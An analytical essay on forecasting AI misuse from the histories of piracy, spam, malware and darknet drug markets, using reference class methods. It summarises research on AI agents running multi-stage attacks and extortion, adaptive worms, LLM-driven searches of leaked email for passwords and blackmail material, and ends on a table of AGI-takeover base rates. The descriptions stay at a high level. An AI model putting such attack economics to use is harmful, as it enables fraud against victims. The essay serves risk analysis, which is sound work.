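# Forecasting AI misuse from the history of piracy, spam, malware and darknet drug markets

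## How forecasting from past cases works

Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to inform the forecast. A base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that class. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of early closure is 30%, which is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next restaurant will close within a year.

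Planners have used the method for two decades to estimate the cost of roads and railways. It is harder to apply to AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. The obvious past cases, other abuses of digital technology such as music piracy and online drug dealing, resemble AI misuse only in some respects.

### The steps, with a road as the example

Suppose a council wants to build a road that its engineers expect to cost £100 million. The forecaster first defines the outcome as the percentage by which the final cost, adjusted for inflation, exceeds the estimate at the time the council decides to build. This is more precise than asking whether the road will go over budget.

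The forecaster next chooses a class of past cases. For the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects in a category that runs from motorways to cycle paths (Flyvbjerg 2006, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*). The forecaster then collects the outcomes of those projects and arranges them in a distribution.

| Share of the 172 projects | Cost overrun was at most | Matching budget for a £100 million road |
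|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | £110 million |
| 50% | 15% | £115 million |
| 80% | 32% | £132 million |
| 90% | 45% | £145 million |

The fourth step is to place the new road in the distribution. The forecaster knows of nothing that sets it apart from the past roads, so they treat it as another draw from the same distribution. A council that accepts a one-in-five chance of overspending needs a budget of £132 million. A ministry with dozens of roads under way might budget £115 million for each, since savings on some will offset overruns on others.

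Last, the forecaster adjusts for what is known about this particular road. Flyvbjerg says the managers may use a smaller addition only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the people who ran the 172 earlier projects. The forecaster never tries to work out what might go wrong on the site.

### Where the method came from

The idea goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977). Their report *Intuitive Prediction* distinguished information about the case itself, such as the plot and author of a new novel, from information about the spread of outcomes in similar cases, such as how novels usually sell. They argued that people rely heavily on the first kind, even when it is scant and unreliable.

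In planning, this habit produces what they named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even among people who have seen earlier projects overrun. Part of the explanation is that many small risks combine into a large one. If a building could be delayed by ten independent problems, such as a strike, a late delivery or freak weather, and each has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the probability of at least one is about 65%. A planner who considers each problem separately will miss this combined risk. The remedy was to ask instead how long such projects usually take.

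Forecasters now call these two approaches the inside view, which uses the details of the case at hand, and the outside view, which uses the outcomes of similar cases. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's example of a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. This is one anecdote, and the base rate came from one man's memory, but he had known about the other teams all along and had not used that knowledge in his first estimate.

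Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away the inside view. They proposed a formula for mixing the two:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what actually happened. When ρ = 0, the expert's impressions have no predictive value and the forecast is the class average, and when ρ = 1, the forecast is the expert's original estimate. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. She thinks she could correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a rough value of 0.6 for ρ, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

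Two of their cautions matter for anything as new as AI misuse. They wrote that some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found, are essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases. They also warned that a forecast adjusted towards the average will almost never predict an outcome more extreme than any yet seen. They accepted this limitation because a forecaster who tries to predict the rare exceptions will also raise many false alarms.

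They also suggested partly avoiding the first difficulty by comparing a different quantity. The development costs of two technologies are hard to compare, but their percentage cost overruns may be comparable.

### What happened when governments used it

In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials to correct project estimates for optimism using data from past projects, and from August 2004 the Department for Transport required local authorities to increase their estimates by percentages drawn from reference classes. The first recorded use came that October, for a second tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated the cost at about £320 million, including an allowance for risk. Consultants applied the percentages for rail to the same base cost and calculated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough.

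Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, measured the results. Before the rule, large British public projects had cost an average of 38% more than estimated. Among 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019, the average overrun was 5%.

The comparison is rough. The earlier figure comes from a Treasury-commissioned review of 50 public projects, while the later group contains only transport schemes, and Park had no data on projects that sponsors cancelled midway. The later budgets already included the additions, and a bigger budget is harder to exceed, so the fall is evidence of better forecasts but only weak evidence of cheaper construction.

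A second comparison offers a little more evidence. Of 68 American projects whose planners did not use the method, 53% finished within budgets meant to be enough for 70% of them. In Britain, 62% of projects finished within budgets meant to be enough for 50%. Individual projects were still hard to predict, with British results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

*Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, found that most direct comparisons favoured the method over conventional estimating. One study in the review found an advantage only where the new project closely resembled those in the reference class, and another concluded that the method was unnecessary in Iceland, where road estimates were already good.

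Some critics also argue that overruns come more from complexity and plain error than from optimism. A road builder can ignore that dispute, since the distribution of overruns is the same whatever caused it. The dispute matters more to someone applying a base rate to a new kind of case, because they cannot tell whether the cause of the old frequency is still present unless they know what it was.

### The reference class problem

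The hardest part of the method is choosing which class of past cases to use, as the British rules illustrate. The Department for Transport's list put guided buses on wheels in the road category and guided buses on tracks in the rail category. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, a £100 million guided bus scheme of a hybrid design would need £132 million if classed as a road and £157 million if classed as a railway. Both classes are reasonable, and the cost records cannot show which one is right.

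Suppose a new case *a* belongs to many classes, *R*₁, *R*₂, up to *R*ₙ, and past cases in class *R*ᵢ had outcome *F* with frequency *f*ᵢ. The forecaster wants a single probability that *a* will have outcome *F* and would like to use the frequency in its class. But the frequencies differ between classes, and the data alone don't determine which one to use. This is the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1876, using the chance that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis would live to sixty-one, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it.

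The narrowest class that fits, such as roads of the same length, in the same region, built by the same contractor, gives the closest comparison but leaves few cases. If 20% of projects in a class overran badly, the standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points with 172 projects and about 14 points with eight. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for books, where an author's previous titles are the most natural comparison but may be too few to show the range of possible sales. Cantarelli and colleagues review a study of 52 projects in which matching on more properties improved accuracy but left fewer matches, which made the results less reliable.

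Forecasters do better when they match cases only on features that affect the outcome. A comparison of house prices should include the number of bathrooms but not the owner's eye colour. However, finding out which features matter takes many past cases, and forecasters of AI misuse have only a handful of markets to learn from. Choosing which past cases to compare with AI harms therefore depends on argument as much as on statistics.

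### Structured analogies

When there are too few past cases to form a distribution, forecasters can still use them systematically through a procedure called structured analogies. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the target and note how each turned out, and an administrator then derives a forecast from their answers. The main test of the procedure is *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007). A working version with the full design circulated earlier under the same title (Green and Armstrong, 2004).

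The researchers wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a stand-off between two countries over a dam. They disguised those that had already happened and discarded answers from anyone who recognised one. For each conflict they listed three to six possible outcomes. Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could recall, scored each from 0 to 10 for similarity and matched its ending to the nearest outcome on the list. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's highest-scored case as the forecast.

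Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts were right 32% of the time using unaided judgement and 46% using the structured procedure. Experts who recalled only one past case were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who recalled two or more. Accuracy was highest, at 60%, among experts who recalled at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, but that figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

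Using a rule to turn the experts' past cases into a forecast also helped. In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted his or her own past cases. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Experts with long experience of managing conflicts were no more accurate. The sample was only eight conflicts, and accuracy varied widely between them, from 92% on the dam to 8% on the takeover.

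Forecasting crime differs from forecasting these conflicts, each of which ended in one decision by a few people. The experts also chose from a short list that contained the answer. A fraud forecaster has to estimate an amount, such as money lost in a year, that depends on thousands of offenders and on defenders who change tactics in response. Many victims never report the crime, so even the outcome of a past case may be uncertain.

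A later experiment comes closer, because its experts had to forecast quantities. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the take-up of two government programmes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. A simplified version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecast themselves, was only 8.4% more accurate than unaided judgement. Two rounds of anonymous forecasts with feedback in between improved accuracy by 27%. A single group of five experts, who recalled similar cases and then debated them over an evening in a restaurant, improved it by 54.4%. These results suggest that recalling past cases helps somewhat in forecasting quantities, but much less than the 2007 figures would suggest.

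### The past markets and the new misuse

AI misuse can be compared with illicit technology markets, meaning illegal or forbidden trade or exchange in goods, services or access that depends on a digital technology. Four of these markets have long enough histories to study: piracy, spam, malware and darknet drug markets.

Digital piracy is the copying and sharing of music, films, games and software without the rights holders' permission. People had swapped copied disks since the early days of home computers, but online music sharing took off in 1999 with Napster, a program that let users copy songs from one another's machines.

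Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, mostly by email, that advertises goods such as pills and counterfeit watches or tries to trick the recipient. In the best-known early example, a computer salesman sent an advertisement to several hundred users of the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, in 1978. Spamming became a business in the 1990s.

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of other people's computers. Viruses were spreading between personal computers by the early 1980s, and by the early 2000s criminals were running online forums to buy and sell malware, access to infected machines and stolen data.

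Darknet drug markets are websites, reachable only through anonymising software, where dealers sell illegal drugs for cryptocurrency and send them by post. Silk Road, the first to become widely known, opened in 2011.

Four forms of AI misuse matter most for the comparison with past cases. Fraudsters use AI to write persuasive messages, clone a relative's voice or fake a face on a video call. Others use it to make sexual images of real people without their consent, often from ordinary photographs. Intruders use it to find weaknesses in computer systems and write code that exploits them. The fourth form, mass messaging, includes automated advertising, propaganda and fake accounts that pose as members of the public. One scheme can combine several of these. A gang that sends a million AI-written messages to steal passwords is engaged in fraud, intrusion and mass messaging at once, so a forecaster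 could reasonably compare it with spam or with malware.

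## The case that AI misuse will follow earlier illicit markets

On one view, spam and malware are similarly useful comparisons for an AI-equipped gang, because people who run illegal schemes online face much the same business problems whichever tool they use. They have to find victims or customers, keep servers running and collect the money without getting caught. AI makes some of that work easier. If the rest stays as hard as before, offenders should adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they did earlier tools, and the growth in crime it brings should level off.

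Most of the research behind this view comes from a small group of researchers linked to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh co-wrote all four of the cybercrime studies that make the case most fully, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate teams would be.

### Cybercrime as a start-up business

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, proposed that researchers treat cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. People who steal bank logins differ from burglars in background, skills and organisation, they wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, and their problems are those of a young technology company. From a series of case studies they built a model with six stages, which Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, later applied to AI:

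1. Preconditions are whatever must exist before anyone can try the crime, such as an anonymous way to pay or a large number of badly secured devices.
2. Barriers to entry are the skills, money or contacts that a newcomer needs.
3. Pathways to scale are ways of turning a one-off success into a business. Rival offenders compete to find one that works.
4. Bottlenecks are the things a growing gang runs short of, such as people who can launder its takings.
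5. Weak defenders are police forces, companies or victims who could stop the crime but lack the means or the motive.
6. Saturation is the point at which competition, scarce victims or better defences stop the crime from growing.

Booters fit the sequence well. A booter is a website that charges a few pounds to knock someone else's internet connection or website offline by flooding it with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained these sites and read operators' and customers' posts on forums and chat channels.

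The preconditions were technical and social. The internet contained many misconfigured machines that would answer a small request with a much larger reply, and an attacker could forge the request so that the reply went to the victim. Political activists had already made flooding attacks famous, and some online gamers wanted to disconnect their opponents during a match.

To launch an attack, a person had to infect enough computers to form a network, called a botnet, or scan the internet for misconfigured machines, and few gamers had the skill to do either. Attacks could scale once people with the skill began renting out their capacity through a website, where customers only had to pay and name a target. Operators also resold capacity to one another, and one operator drew 70% of its attack power from other sites.

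Server administration then limited growth. Hosting companies removed booters and PayPal restricted accounts that received too much money, so someone had to keep moving the servers and replacing the accounts. Few competent people wanted the job, and a booter that lost its administrator could soon lose its customers. Defenders did little to discourage demand, since buyers believed, mostly correctly, that their attacks were too petty to interest the police.

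The booter market became saturated for several reasons. Booters competed for the same misconfigured machines and the same customers, who left after a few days of poor service. New sellers often ended up reselling the capacity of a few large sites. The work paid modestly and offered no prospects, and many operators lost interest and quit.

This account relies on a few volunteers from the cheap end of the market, and professional gangs may work differently. It is also easier to divide a crime's history into six stages than to predict where a new crime will stall. The researchers suggested that the model might also help predict which new crimes would succeed.

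### Why new techniques spread slowly

The business comparison also suggests why criminals seldom innovate. A legitimate start-up can lose money for years while investors wait for a return, but a malware gang has to pay for experiments out of its income and cannot eventually sell shares. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compared this to running a start-up with the finances of an ice-cream stall.

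Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal ideas also face harsher selection than legal ones. No institution protects a promising criminal idea from rivals who steal it or police who shut it down, useful knowledge spreads poorly, and legal technology firms hire away skilled people. Many experiments therefore fail before they grow, and those that succeed take a long time to mature.

A reader of the blog pointed out a weakness in the argument about capital at the time. Ordinary businesses used to start without outside funding, and rented servers have made it cheap to fail and start again. AI makes experiments even cheaper, so a lack of investors may hold criminals back less than it did in 2021.

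Most cybercriminals buy or copy their tools and few write code from scratch, according to *A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022). It reports that phishing kits, which are packaged fake login pages for stealing passwords, had barely changed in 15 years. Academics, security companies and governments discover nearly all new kinds of attack, most of which never reach ordinary criminals. Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, became famous among researchers, but nobody has used it at scale. An offender whose old kit still works has little reason to ask an AI model for a new one.

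Collier and Clayton acknowledge an important exception. When someone reveals a flaw that is trivial to exploit in software that almost everyone uses, attacks can hit very large numbers of systems within hours. This happened in 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. The speed of adoption therefore depends on how easy a discovery is to use. If AI regularly made difficult discoveries easy to use, this part of the case for slow adoption would fail.

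The most distinctive part of the argument concerns the tedious work of keeping illicit services running. Booter staff told Collier and colleagues that they spent most of their time on tasks such as fixing servers, answering customers and dealing with payments. Moderators on criminal forums read through hundreds of messages to remove spam and abuse, often for about $20 a month. One person on a chat channel had built a botnet, got bored and deleted it.

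The history of Zeus, a program for robbing online bank accounts, suggests how much the labour around malware is worth. Copies sold for several thousand dollars until someone leaked the source code and destroyed the market for them. Sellers then charged customers a monthly fee to set up and maintain the program, even though the software itself was now free. On this reasoning, an AI model that writes malware cheaply reduces what was often a small part of the total cost.

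However, AI agents may be good at this kind of routine work. Operators did it by hand largely because they lacked the skill to automate it, and Collier and Clayton found that the few who could automate gained a huge advantage over their rivals. Hughes and colleagues accept that logistics is a likely place for AI to change crime, but they expect people to remain necessary because improvised tools are unreliable and police and technology companies keep changing their defences. More automation would also lead gangs to fight over the same infected machines, servers and customers.

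That answer works best for offenders who run a business. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate has no servers to maintain and no money to launder, so most of the costs in the six-stage model don't apply. Hughes and colleagues draw a related distinction between harms that require skilled adaptation of a model and harms that any untrained user can cause with a public tool. The case for slow adoption is much weaker for the second kind.

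The case also allows for large, professional criminal groups. Lusthaus (2025) describes some organised enough to count as firms, including the gangs behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya, which extorted money by locking victims' files. Such firms could afford to develop AI tools that a booter operator could not, but they would still need people to negotiate with victims and move the money.

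### Who gains from calling an attack sophisticated

Forecasters also have to decide how far to trust reports of new criminal abilities. In October 2015 hackers stole customer details from TalkTalk, a British internet provider, which blamed very clever criminals whose attacks were growing more sophisticated. The culprits were teenagers who had typed database commands into parts of a website that should have rejected them, a technique that existed before they were born. The regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic security.

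Collier and Clayton use this case to argue that almost everyone involved in a cybercrime benefits from exaggerating it. A company looks less negligent if its attacker seems brilliant, and its IT department has a reason to ask for more money. Police can excuse a failure to catch the offender or take more credit for an arrest. Exaggeration also helps security companies sell their products, and the attackers enjoy the reputation.

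American fraud sentencing offers some evidence that more crimes can be labelled sophisticated without the crimes themselves changing much. Judges may lengthen a sentence if the offender used sophisticated means, and the share of frauds they placed in that category rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. A legal scholar cited by Collier and Clayton attributes the rise mainly to a falling standard, since technology had made once-difficult methods easy.

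Hughes and colleagues extend the warning to AI. They argue that security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend, and that what experts can make a model do in a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide to what offenders find worthwhile. Forecasters should therefore not treat the number of striking incidents in company reports as a base rate.

However, a report can be true even if its source has a motive to exaggerate. Collier and Clayton call the SolarWinds intrusion sophisticated because the attackers forged security certificates and had access to thousands of corporate and government websites for a long time before anyone noticed. Evidence from criminals' own conversations tends to understate the threat instead. Hughes and colleagues found little disruption on cybercrime forums, but they did not study professional gangs or government hackers, and people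 who profit from a new method have good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Organisations as the limit on speed

Researchers who study AI in the legal economy make a broader version of the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

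Two of the three had set out the general idea in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay described AI as a technology that, like electricity and the internet, could transform society without behaving like a separate species. It argued that where mistakes are dangerous, widespread use lags decades behind invention.

A fraud gang has to work out which tasks to give an AI model, check the results and fit them into its existing routine. Studies of innovation suggest that firms do this piecemeal and often copy the first use that works without exploring better ones. Hughes and colleagues expect the same of criminals.

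Many of the constraints that slow legal adoption of AI do not apply to misuse. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers before it relies on a new system, while a fraudster can have an AI model make a thousand clumsy phone calls and lose almost nothing on those that fail.

Organisations' slowness to change may also make crime worse, because the defenders are organisations too. Banks need time to change how they check payments, and companies to retrain staff who approve invoices. If small gangs adapt in months and their targets in years, harm could rise sharply in between, even though institutions are changing as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues describe. They call society's resilience to AI risks the most neglected defence.

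### What would prove the view wrong

Hughes and colleagues describe two extreme possible futures. In the milder one, Vibercrime, offenders use AI for coding help and simple automation while the main criminal businesses stay as they are. Skilled people become somewhat more productive, and newcomers flood the market with poor products. The more drastic one, the Stand-Alone Complex, is named after a Japanese animated series about a highly networked society. Criminals could buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box", software that does most of what a whole gang used to do.

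They present these futures as aids to thinking, without dates or numbers. That makes the view hard to test, since its supporters could read a surge in AI crime as a pathway to scale and any lull as saturation. Anyone who holds the view seriously should say what would change their mind. The tests below use the end of 2029 as a deadline. The date and thresholds are judgement calls, and a supporter could reasonably propose others.

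| Question | What the view predicts | What would count against it by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does AI use grow first? | In spam, fraud and other schemes that were already partly automated | Most of the money lost to AI-assisted crime comes from types of crime that did not exist in 2022 |
| How quickly do difficult techniques spread? | Years pass between a laboratory demonstration and routine use | Several such techniques reach many unrelated gangs within six months of publication |
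| How many people does a criminal business need? | Gangs still need staff to run servers, handle victims and launder money | Lone operators with AI agents regularly earn what took a gang of ten in 2022 |
| What happens as more offenders join? | Average takings fall and total losses level off | The number of offenders and their average takings both rise for three years in a row |

As another check, Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge to make sexual images of others with AI, because a high price implies that the safeguards on mainstream models still make the images hard to produce. A steady fall in price would suggest that the safeguards were becoming less effective, although competition between sellers could also lower it.

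Even if every prediction in the table came true, the amount of harm would remain uncertain, because the model predicts that growth will stop but not at what level. AI could increase fraud losses tenfold before they levelled off, and fraud would still have passed through the six stages in order. Anyone preparing for the harm needs an estimate of that level, which has to come from data on particular markets.

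### The crimes that never grew

Critics can object that a model built from well-known crimes suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Suppose that 20 crimes grew large and that all 20 gangs rented out their tools. Suppose also that another 200 crimes fizzled out, and that the offenders in 150 of them rented out their tools too. Only 20 of the 170 crimes with rented tools grew, or about 12%. A researcher who looked only at the successes would greatly overrate how much renting contributes to growth.

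Anderson and colleagues intended their model to explain failures as well as successes, and the sources behind this research include failures. The forum archive used by Collier and colleagues held more than 70 million posts going back to 2002, including posts about abandoned projects, complaints about services that collapsed and remarks by people who gave up. Ventures that nobody mentioned online are still missing.

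If the record contains too many crimes that grew, it makes growth look more common than it is. Correcting this bias would lower the estimated chance that any particular AI scheme becomes a large market, which helps the case for slow and limited adoption.

A sample of mature markets makes the limits on growth look lower and more certain than they are, because researchers can measure where a market levelled off only after it has stopped expanding. This bias adds to the weakness with extreme outcomes that Kahneman and Tversky warned of.

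## The case that AI breaks the pattern

Forecasters can correct for survivorship bias by looking for crimes that never grew. They face a harder problem if AI has changed the conditions that determined whether earlier crimes grew or failed. Such a change, called a structural break, makes past frequencies a poor guide to future ones.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, gives an example involving the EU Council, which amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In two separate runs, an AI agent put the chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year at 95%. The next amendment came in March 2026. Even well-calibrated 95% predictions fail one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little, but a count of past amendments doesn't show why the Council kept amending. People who think AI breaks the pattern expect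 the histories of piracy, spam, malware and darknet drug markets to mislead forecasters in the same way.

### The 2018 warning

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) made an early version of the case, arguing from the properties of AI systems rather than from past crimes. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can do more of the task by adding computing power or making copies. Software also spreads more easily than hardware, and researchers were already reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks.

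Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would ease a trade-off that had long limited online fraud. Phishing messages take little work when every recipient gets the same text, but few people fall for them. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one target and often poses as a friend or colleague, which works better but takes skilled labour. If AI did the research and writing, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk. The group expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

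They argued that criminals would take up AI just as they use electricity, software and computer networks, and that this growing misuse was "not a trend that is particular to AI". On that reading, AI belongs to a larger reference class, general-purpose technologies, in which misuse grows along with ordinary use. Anyone who claims that AI breaks the pattern needs to identify a feature that changes how crime grows and that earlier technologies lacked.

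### Six proposed differences

The most familiar argument that AI breaks the pattern is that its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is close to zero. Williams writes in *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, that AI has lowered the cost of sophisticated attacks "to almost nothing".

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) measured one such cost in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They searched half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company, for things a thief could use. An ordinary scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found about 300 passwords, though roughly 30% of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5% wrong, but even the cheapest services charged $60 to $100.

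The AI search cost 40 to 67 cents per employee, at least 40 times as much as the old tool, which was a simple program. It was still cheap compared with human labour, since a person skimming an average employee's 3,300 emails at ten seconds each would need more than nine hours. "Almost nothing" is therefore a fair description of the AI's cost compared with a human reader's, but not compared with the simple program's.

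Carlini and colleagues attach more importance to copying skilled labour. Until now, they write, an attacker could "either go deep, or go wide, but not both". They express the economics as a formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Suppose a flaw in a program with ten million users costs $50,000 to find and exploit, and the attacker reaches 1% of users and makes $2 from each. The profit is $150,000. A program with 10,000 users has weaker protection, so the attack might cost only $5,000, but its 100 victims bring in $200 and the attacker loses $4,800. If an AI model can find and exploit the flaw for $50, the same attack earns a profit of $150, and the attacker can repeat it on thousands of obscure programs.

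A model can also raise the profit per victim by searching each person's files for whatever they would pay most to keep private. One model searched the Enron emails and found an executive's affair with a colleague without any human help.

The formula has no separate term for the cost of collecting the money, which is included in the profit per victim. Someone who blackmails 10,000 people must run 10,000 negotiations and launder 10,000 payments, which is the kind of routine work that held booters back. This part of the case is strong only if AI agents can do that work too.

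By copying skill, AI also changes who can attack. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls AI a "universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. He argues that the years of training it takes to become a doctor or an engineer also instil a moral code, and that AI gives people the ability without that training. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive".

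A hypothetical example shows why this would make a base rate useless. Suppose 50,000 people have the skill for some destructive act, and each has a 1 in 500,000 chance of wanting to commit it. The expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI gives the skill to 50 million people and the chance rises to 1 in 50,000, the expected number is 1,000. The expected number of attackers has grown ten times as much as the number of people with the skill.

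Amodei says the best objection to his concerns about misuse is the gap between what models could help people do and what bad actors attempt. His main worry is biological weapons, and markets in pirated music or stolen passwords have little bearing on those. Schneier compares AI to the ready-made tools of "script kiddies", hackers who use other people's programs without understanding them, which suggests the historical record is still relevant.

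The same model can write a scam, a false news story and a piece of malware. If banks block one fraud, an offender can turn the model to another with little effort. Total misuse could therefore keep growing while each separate crime levels off, which could undermine forecasts of saturation. However, offenders have also used personal computers and the internet for many kinds of crime, and a new scheme still needs its own contacts and its own way of getting paid.

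Another proposed difference is that AI agents can carry out an attack with little human direction. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a shift in 2025 from AI that assisted individual criminals to agents that ran multi-stage attacks faster than any human team could. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a later case, JadePuffer, in which one hacker used agents to write the attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. An agent rewrote part of the code in 31 seconds. The details come from Sysdig, which sells cloud security. An analyst at another company noticed that the model may have made up the bitcoin address used in the attack.

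Malware has been able to spread from machine to machine on its own since the first worms. A traditional worm repeats the steps its author wrote, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that adapts to each target.

AI capability also improves within months. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were still worse than expert humans at finding software flaws. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

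Two months later, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned in a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They expected advanced hacking abilities to reach the public within the year but cited no specific secret evidence, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. Even if the agencies are right, better models will change the amount of crime only if offenders give up tools that still work, such as old phishing kits.

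The last difference is that a few companies run the strongest models and can monitor users and cut them off. Nobody can do that with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Schneier expects such models to defeat commercial safeguards in the long run. An analyst told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT for now, because open models require more expertise and computing power. Future misuse therefore depends partly on what a handful of firms decide to release or restrict, and frequencies from the spam era provide no information about those decisions.

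The table compares these features with the four earlier markets. The ratings are judgements, and someone who knows one of the markets well might change a few.

| Proposed difference | Piracy | Spam | Malware | Darknet drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit costs almost nothing | Yes: copying a file | Yes: sending an email | Yes: infecting another machine | No: someone must make and post every gram |
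| Skilled labour can be copied | Partly: one person breaks a game's copy protection and everyone shares the result | Partly: senders reuse templates and fake login pages | Partly: programs repeat fixed steps | No |
| One tool serves many crimes | No | Partly: advertising, fraud and password theft | Partly: an infected machine can steal logins or join a flooding attack | Partly: some sites also sell forged documents and stolen data |
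| Attacks or sales run without a person | Partly: programs share files unattended | Partly: software sends, people handle replies | Partly: worms spread alone but cannot adapt | No: people pack and post |
| Capability improves within months | No | Partly: senders reword messages to beat filters | Partly: new flaws appear quickly, but many tools change slowly | No |
| A few firms supply it alongside free copies | Partly: record companies sold music while free copies circulated | No | Partly: sellers charged to run Zeus after its code leaked | No |

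AI has a near-zero marginal cost, unlike darknet drugs. Piracy, spam and malware also have near-zero marginal costs, so this feature of AI is not a reason to reject spam as a precedent.

Malware is the closest precedent of the four, since it has at least part of every feature on this list. Because every feature has some precedent, the case for a break rests on their degree and combination. Cheap attacks used to be uniform, which made them easier to block, because a filter that recognised one message or program could stop its copies. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls the joining of breadth and depth "a qualitative shift", and notes that agents can change their methods when they meet a defence. If that happens widely, forecasts based on the histories of spam and malware will overestimate defenders. But AI also helps defenders. Brundage and colleagues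 pointed out that large mail providers use data from all their users to improve one shared filter.

### Whether any class fits

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, writes that rapid progress, the use of AI in AI research and political uncertainty "limit the utility of historical analogies".

*Against most AI risk analogies*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the way people choose their comparisons. One researcher had compared raising an AI to raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee, which might attack its owner as an adult. The essay asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, and calls for detailed arguments about AI itself instead. It concerns AI that acts against its makers' wishes, but the complaint applies equally to misuse. People can choose spam, which filters mostly keep out of sight, to reassure the public, or ransomware to alarm it.

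The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem also affects accounts of probability that aren't based on frequencies, including the one that treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. An expert who thinks of voice-cloning scams as a new crime may give one probability that losses will double, and another after thinking of them as telephone fraud with more convincing impersonation.

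*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a philosophy paper from 2025, argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. These tools can help an insurer with a million customers, but a forecaster asking how the arrival of AI will affect crime is much closer to predicting an individual case.

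How far can the answer move? In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for a different outcome, catastrophe caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). His estimates of human extinction within 50 years include these:

| Past cases | Weighted average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
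| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | nearly 0 to 58.5% |
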